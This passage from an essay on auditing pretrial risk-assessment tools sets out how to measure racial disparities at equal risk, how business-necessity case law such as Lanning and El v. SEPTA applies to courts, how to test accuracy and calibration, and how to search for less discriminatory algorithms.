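| Estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among people who would not commit misconduct | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| Release rate among people who would | 59.0% | 53.0% |

White defendants were released more often in both rows, by 3.8 and 6.0 points. The average of these differences, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, is about 4.7 points of the raw 7.2-point gap. Arnold and colleagues, who adjust for court and time, put it at 4.2 of 6.8 points, or 62 per cent. The remaining 38 per cent reflects the difference in estimated risk. They found a disparity against Black defendants for 87 per cent of judges, and calculated that closing the gap would mean releasing about 2,600 more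 Black defendants a year.

The method depends on extending a trend beyond the data. Fitting a straight line instead of a flexible curve raises the unexplained share to 79 per cent. That share would fall to zero only if the Black misconduct rate were 51.6 per cent, far above any of the estimates. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods would inflate the measured risk of Black defendants and make the study understate the disparity among people who behave alike. The result was similar when Arnold and colleagues counted only missed hearings, which depend less on policing.

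They also warned against adjusting for every available fact about the defendant, a common habit in audits. Adjusting for criminal history and the type of charge shrank their estimate by 17 per cent. If those facts differ by race and judges give them more weight than they deserve as predictors, that excess weight causes part of the disparity. Controlling for the facts then removes some of what the audit is meant to find.

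The four-fifths rule is a poor guide to how much of a disparity needs explaining. New York's release rates would pass it, with a ratio of 69.5 ÷ 76.7 = 0.91, although most of the gap remained among people of equal risk. COMPAS failed it in Broward County, where base rates accounted for about half of the gap. Arnold and colleagues thought that winning a disparate-impact case would probably require a gap at equal risk, and that this might not be enough. They wrote this before the Justice Department repealed the Title VI rule they expected to apply to courts.

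### The same comparison for algorithms

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method to a machine-learning risk tool they built. They trained it on the released defendants, using their current charges and criminal histories but not race, ethnicity or sex. They set the cut-off so that the tool recommended release for 73 per cent of defendants, the same share that judges had released.

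The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 points more often, and a gap of 7.9 points (76 per cent of the total) remained among people with equal potential for misconduct. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points at equal risk. Both gaps are larger than the 4.2 points for the city's judges. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the disparity, and replacing the judges' decisions with either model's recommendations would have increased it. But no court used these models, so the study does not measure how judges would have responded to them.

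A calibrated tool could not have avoided part of this gap. Comparing people with the same eventual outcome is a way of comparing error rates. Chouldechova's identity implies that a tool whose recommendations have the same predictive value for both groups will generally favour the group with the lower base rate, even among people who behave alike, and here the estimated misconduct rates differed by nine points. Arnold and colleagues call the whole 7.9 points discrimination, on the principle that a person should not fare worse because others of the same race have a higher average risk. A county could reject that principle and defend the gap as the result of accurate prediction, but it would then have to prove that the predictions were accurate.

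Most auditors have outcomes only for released defendants. When Arnold and colleagues used only that group, the estimated gap was 1.2 points smaller. This small difference is somewhat reassuring for a county that doesn't assign judges at random, but it comes from a city that released nearly three-quarters of defendants. Where judges detain more people, the released group is less typical of all defendants and the error could be larger.

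Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced the cause more precisely to a tool's inputs. By their definition, a tool discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between people of different races who would behave the same way. If Black defendants who would appear for every hearing have more prior arrests than white defendants who would do the same, a tool that counts prior arrests will score them higher. Using the New York data, they measured these differences and removed them from the inputs. The new algorithms had no measured discrimination. They also predicted more accurately because they corrected for the missing outcomes of detained people. This weakens the claim that a fairer tool must be less accurate, but the impossibility results still hold, since scores with equal error rates cannot be calibrated for groups with different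 base rates.

### *Connecticut v. Teal* and the bottom line

An audit sometimes finds that a tool is skewed but the overall result is fair, because judges have corrected for the skew. The Supreme Court rejected the "bottom line" defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*. Winnie Teal and three colleagues had worked provisionally as supervisors for almost two years when they failed the written exam and lost the chance of a permanent post. The state promoted other Black candidates, but that did not help these four.

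The majority ruled for the plaintiffs because Title VII protects individuals. Justice Powell objected in dissent that since the plaintiffs had used group totals to prove that the exam had a disparate impact, the state should have been able to answer with the group totals for the whole process. His objection has some statistical merit. But the totals at the two stages measure different things, and the promotion figures could not show that the exam was a sound reason to reject anyone.

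A risk tool is most like the exam when its score acts as a barrier. If a county's rules keep everyone above a certain score in jail until a later hearing, the people held don't benefit from a judge's leniency towards others. By the reasoning in *Teal*, the county should have to justify the cut-off even if release rates are equal across groups by the time of trial.

The argument is weaker when a judge reads the score alongside the charge, the defence lawyer's account and the defendant's ties to the area, because a high score then doesn't automatically prevent release. The auditor would need evidence that the score changes decisions. One way to get it is to compare defendants just below a cut-off with those just above it, who differ little except in the label the judge sees. If release rates drop sharply at the cut-off, the label is affecting who goes to jail, and the people it affects still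 have a complaint even if totals elsewhere in the county are equal.

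## Judging whether the disparity is justified

A county may have a good reason for a cut-off that widens a racial gap. In employment law, the equivalent defence is business necessity. The 1991 Act requires the employer to prove it but does not define "job related" or "business necessity". How strictly judges read these terms matters a great deal for court tools, because most tools predict rearrest better than chance. A lenient judge would accept that as justification, while a strict one would ask what the prediction is for and why the cut-off is where it is.

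### *Albemarle Paper* and validation

Duke Power lost *Griggs* because it had never properly studied its tests. The employer in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a North Carolina paper mill, also lost, even though an industrial psychologist had compared its workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings and found statistically significant correlations in several groups of jobs.

The Supreme Court found the study inadequate. The supervisors had ranked their workers by a standard so vague that nobody could tell which criteria they had used. The workers in the study were mostly white, experienced and near the top of the promotion ladder, whereas the people who would take the test were younger and often Black. High scores among the best senior staff did not show what a beginner needed for a junior job. The Court required an employer to prove, by professionally acceptable methods, that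 a discriminatory test predicts "important elements of work behavior".

Risk tools can have the same faults. Arrests depend partly on police decisions, as the mill's ratings depended on supervisors' opinions. A county that validates its tool only on released defendants also studies an unrepresentative group, because judges will use the scores for people they would otherwise have jailed.

Two years later, in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, Alabama defended minimum heights and weights for prison guards by arguing that guards need to be strong. The Court answered that if the job required strength, the state should test for it directly.

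### *Lanning* and the pass mark

A correlation can justify using a test without justifying its pass mark. That was the issue in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. The transit authority, SEPTA, had hired Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist, to design a fitness test for its police. Davis rode the trains for about 20 hours and asked 20 experienced officers what the job required. They thought an officer should be able to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected this as too easy and recommended 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 per cent of men and 6.7 per cent of women passed, an impact ratio of 0.12.

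SEPTA's statisticians found that fitter officers made more arrests and won more commendations, but the Third Circuit held that this did not support the 12-minute pass mark for the run. One of SEPTA's experts had testified that the relationship was linear, so the same data would justify any cut-off, including one that excluded virtually all women. The court held that, under the 1991 Act, a discriminatory cut-off must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". SEPTA's personnel records cast doubt on whether 12 minutes was that minimum. SEPTA had promoted officers who failed the fitness test. It had also hired a woman by clerical error after she failed the run, and she was repeatedly nominated for Officer of the Year.

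The case went back to the trial judge, and in 2002 SEPTA won. The appeal court accepted that an employer may require applicants to have a better than 5 to 20 per cent chance of succeeding. Even the strict standard therefore gives an employer some discretion, if it has evidence about the cut-off itself.

### *El v. SEPTA*

The closest employment precedent for a risk tool also involved SEPTA. In January 2000 a contractor conditionally hired Douglas El to drive buses for people with disabilities, then fired him within weeks when a background check revealed a 1960 murder conviction. El was 15 when the killing happened in a gang fight, and he testified that he had not fired the shot. He served three and a half years and had no other violent offence. SEPTA's contract permanently barred anyone with a violent conviction and imposed a seven-year ban for certain other crimes. El argued that these bans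 fell more heavily on Black and Hispanic applicants.

In the Third Circuit's *Douglas El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007), Judge Thomas Ambro found the *Lanning* formula awkward because El could drive a bus, but SEPTA worried that he might hurt a passenger. Ambro adapted the test to risk, requiring that a policy "accurately distinguish" applicants whose risk is unacceptable from everyone else. The policy need not do so perfectly, and it can be a fixed rule if it meets that standard. SEPTA had stressed that nobody can predict which offenders will reoffend. Ambro gave this little weight, because nobody can predict which people with clean records will offend either; one SEPTA driver with no convictions had raped a passenger.

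SEPTA's evidence was thin. Its experts relied on Justice Department figures on prisoners in the first three years after release, but El had been free for more than 35. For the longer period, SEPTA relied on the professional opinion of the criminologist Alfred Blumstein. He wrote that the risk falls with every crime-free year, but that criminologists could not say it ever reaches the level of someone with no violent past, though the difference "might be small". The court held that a small difference was enough because the passengers were so vulnerable.

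El's lawyers questioned eight SEPTA employees, and none could explain why the authority had chosen this policy. Even its drafter could say little about the research behind it. The Third Circuit found this troubling but still ruled for SEPTA, because Title VII requires a policy to be accurate but not to have been carefully drafted. El had neither hired an expert nor questioned SEPTA's. The court said the case would have gone to a jury if an expert had testified that former offenders eventually become no riskier than average. In 2009 Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura published estimates of when this happens. For people first arrested for robbery at 18, the risk of a new arrest fell to that of the general population after about eight years.

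A defendant who challenges a risk tool could lose as El did, for lack of a rebuttal. An independent audit can supply one. A county's careless or missing records may help to prove a discriminatory purpose, but under *El* they do not prove that the tool is inaccurate.

### The 2026 opinion and its critics

In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that business necessity "is not a high bar" and that an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Under the opinion, background checks and aptitude tests are presumptively job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can lead to liability. SEPTA would have met this standard without expert testimony.

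The Office defended the low bar by arguing that fear of lawsuits pushes employers towards race-based decisions. It cited *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that housing authorities and developers must have "leeway" to explain their policies. It also complained about the cost of validation. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for studies that compare scores with later performance.

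The complaint about paperwork has some force, especially for small employers, but it supports simpler rules of proof. The low bar is harder to reconcile with the statute, because Congress directed courts to use the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Even in *Wards Cove*, which Congress set out to overturn, the Court said that an insubstantial justification would not be enough. The Office of Legal Counsel also presumes that high school graduation requirements are job-related, although the Supreme Court struck one down in *Griggs*. The Office responds that Duke Power's history of segregation raised a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk.

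According to Husch Blackwell's summary, the former EEOC leaders who replied to the opinion, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, objected that the Office had relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also noted that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They were especially concerned that employers could adopt automated hiring systems without checking whether the scores were related to the job. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, answered in its guide for workers, *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, that a disparity alone does not create liability, because an employer can still justify the practice.

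Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers expect opponents of disparate-impact liability to use the opinion to ask the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Federal policy on criminal records has moved in the same direction. On 28 October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records. The agency added that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted in response to the guidance.

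### From the workplace to the courtroom

A county that wants to defend its tool as a business necessity must first state the tool's purpose. Before trial, the two accepted purposes are getting the defendant back to court and protecting the public in the meantime. At sentencing, the judge is mainly punishing a past act, and future risk is one of several considerations.

For a court tool, "job related" means that the tool predicts something the judge may lawfully act on at the hearing where it is used. The PSA's failure-to-appear score is relevant to pretrial release but not to sentencing, because a defendant bound for prison has no more pretrial hearings to miss. Under "business necessity", following *Lanning*, the score at which a defendant's treatment changes should mark a level of risk that justifies the change. For example, a cut-off suitable for assigning extra reminder calls may be far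 too low for jailing defendants.

The best argument for borrowing the defence is *El*, in which a court applied it to a rule about who is likely to commit a crime. *Reconsidering Disparate Impact Under Title VII* (Struebing, 2016) used *El* as a case study for treating business necessity as risk management, which also fairly describes a bail hearing. The defence places the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the practice, and a county can get the data far more easily than a defendant in jail can. It also requires officials to commit to one purpose, so they cannot switch between defending a tool as a guide to flight and as a guide to violence.

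There are serious objections to applying the business-necessity defence to pretrial detention. An employer with one vacancy has to turn somebody away and may prefer the best candidate, but a judge can release one defendant without jailing another. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court wrote that "liberty is the norm" before trial and detention an exception. It upheld a federal law that requires prosecutors to prove dangerousness by clear and convincing evidence.

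The small difference that satisfied the court in *El* would fall far short of that. Suppose a tool flags a group of defendants of whom 3 per cent are arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. That difference may be statistically significant, but a county that jailed 100 flagged defendants would prevent about three such arrests while also jailing about 97 people who would not have been arrested for a violent crime.

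Public safety is a weightier purpose than an employer's productivity, and this may justify a county in accepting less risk. But the county still needs evidence as strong as an employer's about how large the risk is.

Another objection is that validation can make an unfair practice look scientific. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* argues that any method of prediction carries past inequalities into the future. In an employment-style validation study, accurate forecasts of arrests would count in a tool's favour even where the arrests reflect unequal policing. An auditor can guard against this by examining the outcome the tool predicts as closely as its scores.

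Employment law therefore offers good questions for auditing a court's tool, but its threshold for justifying a disparity is too low for decisions about jail. The auditor should ask what the tool predicts, for whom, how accurately, and why the cut-off is where it is. The law on detention should then determine how convincing the answers must be, with stronger evidence required when a score can lead to a greater loss of liberty.

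### Accuracy and calibration

Validation studies usually report accuracy as the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one defendant who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the first had the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_1 = S_0)$$

Here *S*₁ is the score of the person with the outcome and *S*₀ is the score of the person without it. The value is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Many criminal-justice tools fall between 0.65 and 0.75, so they rank the wrong person as riskier in about 25% to 35% of such pairs.

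An auditor should ask for a separate AUC for each group. Indiana's pretrial tool predicted less accurately for Black defendants than for white ones in a sample of 2,570 defendants from several sites. Equal AUCs are not enough to clear a tool, however, because the groups' false positive rates can still differ widely. If a tool has only two ratings, its AUC is the average of its true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom it flagged) and its true negative rate (the share of people without the outcome whom it did not flag). In Barenstein's corrected counts for Broward County, with medium and high scores combined, the AUC is (72.1 + 55.2) ÷ 2 = 63.7 per cent for Black defendants and (51.2 + 76.5) ÷ 2 = 63.9 per cent for white defendants, or about 0.64 for both. The false positive rates are 44.8 per cent for Black defendants and 23.5 per cent for white defendants.

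The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a vendor doubled every estimated probability, the AUC would stay the same and every estimate would be wrong. The auditor therefore needs to test calibration in each group too.

Calibration is difficult to test in small groups. Suppose 60 of 200 white defendants with a score of 4 were rearrested, compared with 10 of 50 Hispanic defendants with the same score. The rates are 30 and 20 per cent, which suggests that the tool overpredicts rearrest for Hispanic defendants, but the difference is not statistically significant (*z* is about 1.4). The auditor could combine neighbouring scores or several years of data. If the numbers are still too small, the county should report that calibration for that group is unknown, rather than treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that the tool is fair.

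The data should also come from the place where judges use the tool. In *Lanning*, SEPTA cited Davis's study of police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, which supported the same level of fitness. The Third Circuit gave it no weight because the trial judge had not found that the two police forces did comparable work. A vendor's national study has a similar weakness, because missed hearings depend on bus routes, court schedules and reminders, while arrests depend on local policing. If a county starts sending text reminders, its tool may then overstate the risk of a missed hearing, so the auditor should check that the validation data are recent as well as local.

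### The right outcome and a defensible cut-off

A tool that accurately predicts the outcome in the records can still be poor at predicting the legally relevant one. The table shows invented results for a county that released 10,000 defendants and rated 2,000 of them high-risk.

| Outcome before trial | Rated high-risk (2,000) | Everyone else (8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 900 (45%) | 1,600 (20%) |
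| Arrest for a violent crime | 50 (2.5%) | 150 (1.9%) |
| Missed a hearing | 600 (30%) | 900 (11%) |
| Fled to avoid prosecution | 20 (1%) | 80 (1%) |

This tool would score well in a validation study that measured any new arrest or missed hearings. Its rating is much less informative about violence and useless for identifying people who flee. Most of the defendants who missed a hearing may have forgotten the date or been unable to leave work.

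This kind of mismatch is easy to overlook because violent arrests and deliberate flight are rare, while minor arrests and missed hearings are common. A score trained on the common outcomes will mostly reflect them. The PSA reduces the problem by scoring violence separately, but its failure-to-appear score still counts missed hearings without distinguishing flight from other absences. In Illinois, a judge may detain a defendant as a flight risk only on proof of "willful flight", which means deliberate conduct to avoid prosecution. A failure-to-appear score cannot prove this on its own, however well it predicts absences.

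The auditor should write down the outcome named in the statute that authorises the decision, then check whether the validation study measured it. If the statute refers to danger to another person, for example, a study of all arrests measures the wrong outcome.

The high-risk cut-off needs its own justification. COMPAS rates roughly the top 30 per cent of its norm group as high-risk. If everyone in the norm group became half as likely to reoffend and the ranking stayed the same, the top 30 per cent would still be rated high-risk. The label therefore does not show whether a defendant is dangerous enough to need supervision or detention, which a *Lanning*-style test would require it to show.

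A county can defend a cut-off more directly by stating the outcome rate at each score and the trade-off it has accepted. If it detains people whose chance of a violent arrest is *p*, it jails (1 − *p*)/*p* people who would not have been arrested for violence for each person who would have been. That means four people jailed unnecessarily to prevent one violent arrest at 20 per cent, and 19 at 5 per cent. Officials cannot determine from statistics alone which of these is acceptable, but if they have never worked out the figure, they cannot claim that their cut-off measures a necessary level of risk.

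### What published validations have found

Large validation studies have found fewer calibration problems than the COMPAS controversy might suggest. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) examined 34,794 people assessed with the federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which officers use to plan supervision. The tool strongly predicted new arrests for both Black and white people, and a given score meant essentially the same probability of arrest in each group.

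Black people still scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen Black person would outscore a randomly chosen white person about 60 per cent of the time. Whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule depends on the cut-off. If 60 per cent of white people fell below it, about 47 per cent of Black people would too, and the tool would fail with a ratio of 0.78. If 80 per cent of white people fell below it, about 69 per cent of Black people would too, and the tool would pass with a ratio of 0.87. A tool with good evidence of validity can therefore still create a disparity that somebody has to justify.

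Skeem and Lowenkamp attributed 66 per cent of the racial difference in PCRA scores to criminal history. The difference could still do harm at sentencing, because courts already consider criminal history and a judge who also relied on the PCRA would count the same record twice. Lowenkamp advised against using the tool for sentencing or release decisions without new research, since the evidence for it comes from supervision. A county that moves a tool from one kind of decision to another should expect to validate it again.

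The PSA has been tested in the setting where judges use it. Matthew DeMichele and colleagues evaluated it on more than 160,000 Kentucky cases and reported in 2020 that each of its three scores had an AUC of about 0.65, which is well above chance and typical of pretrial tools. This result would support a claim that the scores are relevant to release, but not any particular row of a county's release conditions matrix, because the AUC covers the whole range of scores and is the same wherever the county puts its cut-off.

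Results for COMPAS are less reassuring for Hispanic defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) compared them with non-Hispanic defendants over a two-year follow-up. According to the abstract in the American Judges Association's *Risk Assessment* (2019), COMPAS differed in validity between the two groups and overestimated both general and violent recidivism among Hispanic defendants.

The four-fifths rule would not have detected this, because Hispanic defendants in ProPublica's Broward data were more likely than Black or white defendants to receive a low-risk score, so their impact ratio was no cause for concern. A group with a high rate of favourable scores can still deserve a higher one, and an auditor who validates a tool only for groups that fail the four-fifths rule could overlook it. Every group large enough to analyse therefore needs a calibration test. Anyone repeating the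 comparison on the Broward records should first remove the extra recidivists that Barenstein found.

The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, has separate scales for general and violent recidivism and separate versions for men and women. A low score helps prisoners use credits towards earlier release from prison. A December 2021 review for the Justice Department found AUCs above 0.7 but uneven calibration. The tool tended to overpredict general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, and it underpredicted violent recidivism for some minority groups.

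These figures don't measure how a county's pretrial tool performs, because PATTERN scores convicted prisoners and predicts what they will do over several years after release. Its outcome data are also more complete than a bail court's, since most prisoners are eventually released and researchers can then track what they do. The reviewers' method still applies to pretrial tools. They tested each scale separately for each group, and a single overall test would have hidden errors that ran in opposite directions for general and violent recidivism. Pretrial tools also need regular review, because they can lose calibration as policing and the population change.

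### *Ewert v. Canada*

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what a government owes people when it assesses them with tools that haven't been adequately validated for their group. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to estimate risks such as violent and sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Correctional Service had known of concerns about their accuracy for Indigenous prisoners since 2000, but kept using them without research to resolve those concerns.

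Canadian law requires the Service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that this duty covers risk scores and that the Service had breached it. Ewert could establish the breach without proving that the tools were biased against Indigenous people, because the Service had good reason to doubt them and had failed to investigate. The Court did not ban the tools, but it said the Service would have to do the research and might have to stop using any that proved unreliable.

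Ewert lost his constitutional claims. To show that the tools deprived him of liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using them had no rational connection to the government's goals, such as public safety, and the evidence did not show this. Using the five tools therefore passed a test of rationality even though it breached a duty of accuracy. American judges would face a similar choice between the 2026 opinion's version of business necessity and the one in *El*. A county could meet the 2026 version with a plausible explanation of why criminal history matters, but *El* would require evidence that its scores are accurate for the people it jails.

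The ruling interprets a Canadian statute and does not bind American courts, but its approach suits counties where a group is too small for a conclusive study. Neither officials nor defendants there can prove whether a tool is calibrated for, say, Native Americans. Under a duty like the one in *Ewert*, the county could not assume that the tool was calibrated. It would have to pool data with other counties or commission research, and an auditor could reasonably advise judges to give the score little weight for that group in the meantime.

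## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a disparate-impact claim comes from *Albemarle*, where the Supreme Court remarked that even if an employer proves its test is job-related, a worker can still show that another test would serve the employer's interest "without a similarly undesirable racial effect". The employer, a paper mill, had already lost at the second step, so the Court did not explain what such a test would look like. Congress put the step into the 1991 Act without defining what counts as an alternative. Lawyers still disagree about who has to look for one and how well it has to work.

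### Who has to search

In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer claiming business necessity must show that no acceptable alternative would work as well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts followed within three years. *Albemarle* instead left it to the worker to prove that such an alternative existed, and the 1991 Act did the same.

Under the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines (29 C.F.R. § 1607.3(B)), an employer's validity study should still include "an investigation of suitable alternative selection procedures" and of other ways to use the same procedure "which have as little adverse impact as possible". If two procedures are "substantially equally valid for a given purpose", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. An employer that has validated its test and made a reasonable effort to find alternatives may keep using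 the test until it is due for review. For a risk tool, other ways to use the same procedure would include changing the cut-off while keeping the same points table.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a reasonable search part of the employer's defence at the second step. It argues that a model is not "necessary" if its developer could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. Developers already train and compare many versions of a model, so adding a disparity figure to the comparison takes little extra work. Plaintiffs often lack the data, money and technical knowledge to do the same. They could still win at the third step by finding an alternative the developer missed.

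This reading of the 1991 Act is debatable, because the Act requires the complaining party to demonstrate the alternative. Black and colleagues reply that some courts have continued to treat alternatives as part of the employer's burden, as a federal appeals court did in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006). Their practical argument is stronger, especially in criminal courts, because a defendant in jail has no means of retraining a risk tool. The county can test other cut-offs and release conditions itself, but only the vendor can vary the formula of a tool like COMPAS. A county that wants the vendor to search for alternatives should require it in the contract.

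### How well an alternative has to work

The 2026 opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel requires a plaintiff to prove that the alternative is "equally effective", taking cost into account, and the plaintiff loses if cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The statute does not contain the words "an equally effective", which the Office inserted in square brackets when quoting it. They come from *Wards Cove* and from an earlier opinion, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), that had the support of only four justices.

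Congress rejected the *Wards Cove* standard for alternatives in 1991, so Black and colleagues conclude that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost something. Lower courts have used standards such as "equally effective" and "equally valid". The EEOC suggested "comparably effective" in 2023, and the federal housing department rejected the stricter standard for housing cases.

The choice of standard decided the outcome at Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. An independent monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. By trying different subsets of the model's inputs and different settings, the monitor found several models with smaller disparities. It considered them good enough because their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure.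 Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. By then the process had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model.

If a county validates a tool on 2,000 defendants, 500 of whom have a new arrest, an AUC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.03 in either direction. An alternative with an AUC of 0.64 is hard to tell apart from the current tool, so it would be unreasonable to reject it for being less accurate. But margins are wider in small counties, where a much worse tool could also count as equivalent. Officials would do better to decide in advance how many extra mistakes they would accept.

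### Equally accurate tools with different disparities

Two tools can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. In the invented example below, 430 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants are arrested again.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly rated above low-risk | 250 | 200 |
| White defendants wrongly rated above low-risk | 160 | 210 |
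| Black defendants wrongly rated low-risk | 110 | 150 |
| White defendants wrongly rated low-risk | 180 | 140 |
| **Total mistakes** | **700** | **700** |
| Black defendants rated low-risk | 430 | 520 |
| White defendants rated low-risk | 720 | 630 |
| **Impact ratio** | **0.60** | **0.83** |

Both tools are right 65 per cent of the time. They make the same number of each kind of mistake and rate the same number of people low-risk, but only tool B passes the four-fifths rule. However, tool B rates 90 fewer white defendants low-risk than the other tool does, and it wrongly rates 50 more white defendants above low-risk.

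Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a tool must be before a smaller disparity necessarily makes it less accurate. Applied to a risk tool, their measure of usefulness, *U*, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool rates low-risk, minus *λ* times the share of people with a new arrest whom it rates low-risk. The weight *λ* is larger if the second kind of rating matters more. A tool with equal low-risk rates and at least the same usefulness exists, mathematically, as long as *U* is no higher than

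$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_w}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_b}{n_-}\right](q_w - q_b)$$

Here *n_w* and *n_b* are the numbers of white and Black defendants, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people without and with a new arrest, and *q_w* and *q_b* are the shares of white and Black defendants who had no new arrest.

With Barenstein's corrected counts for Broward County and *λ* = 1, the limit is 0.92, while COMPAS scores 0.30. If someone started with a perfect tool and changed the ratings of 269 white defendants without a new arrest from low-risk to high-risk, the low-risk rates would be equal. The tool would still classify 95 per cent of the 5,271 defendants correctly, while COMPAS classified 65 per cent correctly. A vendor therefore can't argue that different base rates alone make any reduction in disparity too damaging to accuracy. But the formula doesn't show that anyone could build such a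 tool from the information a court has.

### Running the search

A county or vendor could search as follows.

1. Set the accuracy floor before seeing any results by race. For example, the AUC may fall by no more than 0.01, and neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate may rise.
2. Divide past cases at random into three parts: one for training candidate tools, one for choosing between them and one for a final test.
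3. Train many candidates, varying the inputs, the years of criminal history, the type of model and its settings. Keep a record of every candidate.
4. On the second part of the data, discard candidates below the floor and compare the impact ratios of the rest. Set each cut-off so that every candidate rates the same share of all defendants low-risk.
5. Test the chosen candidate once on the third part, then again on new cases as they arrive.

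The final test matters because the best of 100 candidates will look good partly by luck. If the current tool's ratio is 0.70 and the chosen candidate's is 0.79 on the second part but 0.75 on the third, the county should report 0.75. Like most pretrial validation studies, this test covers only released defendants.

Laufer and colleagues show why an alternative should be tested on data that wasn't used to find it. If no two people have identical records, someone can always memorise the cases and write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set and has no disparity on another. In a lawsuit, both sides may already have seen all the data, in which case a court would have to judge whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new cases. A simple points table is more likely to do so than a complex model fitted after the dispute began.

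They also proved that finding the *least* discriminatory tool is computationally intractable in general, but that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently get very close. In their experiments, they chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates from 100 similar ones. On a data set for predicting income, this reduced the gap on unseen data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. For one type, random forests, the models also became slightly more useful. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the method brought no significant improvement.

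Even on the income data, the random forest that looked best during selection was best on unseen data less than 40 per cent of the time. A developer acting in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing developers for this, while Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use a rejected model as evidence. Both positions are reasonable if the court asks what the developer knew at the time. A developer that saw a clear improvement on unseen data and ignored it has more to explain than one that chose between nearly identical models.

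*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) replaced random sampling with mixed-integer programming, which can search every linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted inputs. The method looks for the model with the smallest disparity among those whose false positive and false negative rates are no worse than the current model's. If it finds none, it can prove that no such linear model exists for those data. A points table is a linear model, so this method could help a county as well as its critics.

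Researchers ran 18 audits using three consumer-finance data sets and found a less discriminatory alternative in every one, sometimes after allowing error rates to rise by half a percentage point. The improvement persisted on unseen data in 15 of the 18. In one credit audit, the disparity fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. But the audits compared how often men and women, or people with short and long credit histories, were wrongly refused. They did not measure impact ratios by race.

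There is no agreed point at which a developer can stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes a stopping rule based on an upper limit on how much further training more models could reduce the disparity. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model*, based on 35 interviews, found that lenders' searches vary widely, even though lenders have run fairness programmes for decades. All of this evidence comes from lending or income prediction, so it shows that the methods can work but not how much they would improve a court's tool.

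### Options tested on court records

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, searched for alternatives to COMPAS using ProPublica's Broward data. They considered models that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences, kept the ones whose average prediction error was within about 1 per cent of COMPAS's, and looked for the largest and smallest racial gaps among them. The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for Black defendants than for white ones, in percentage points.

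| Defendants compared | COMPAS | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.4 | −6.0 | 12.0 |
| With a new offence | 15.6 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| Without a new offence | 17.4 | 4.4 | 11.7 |

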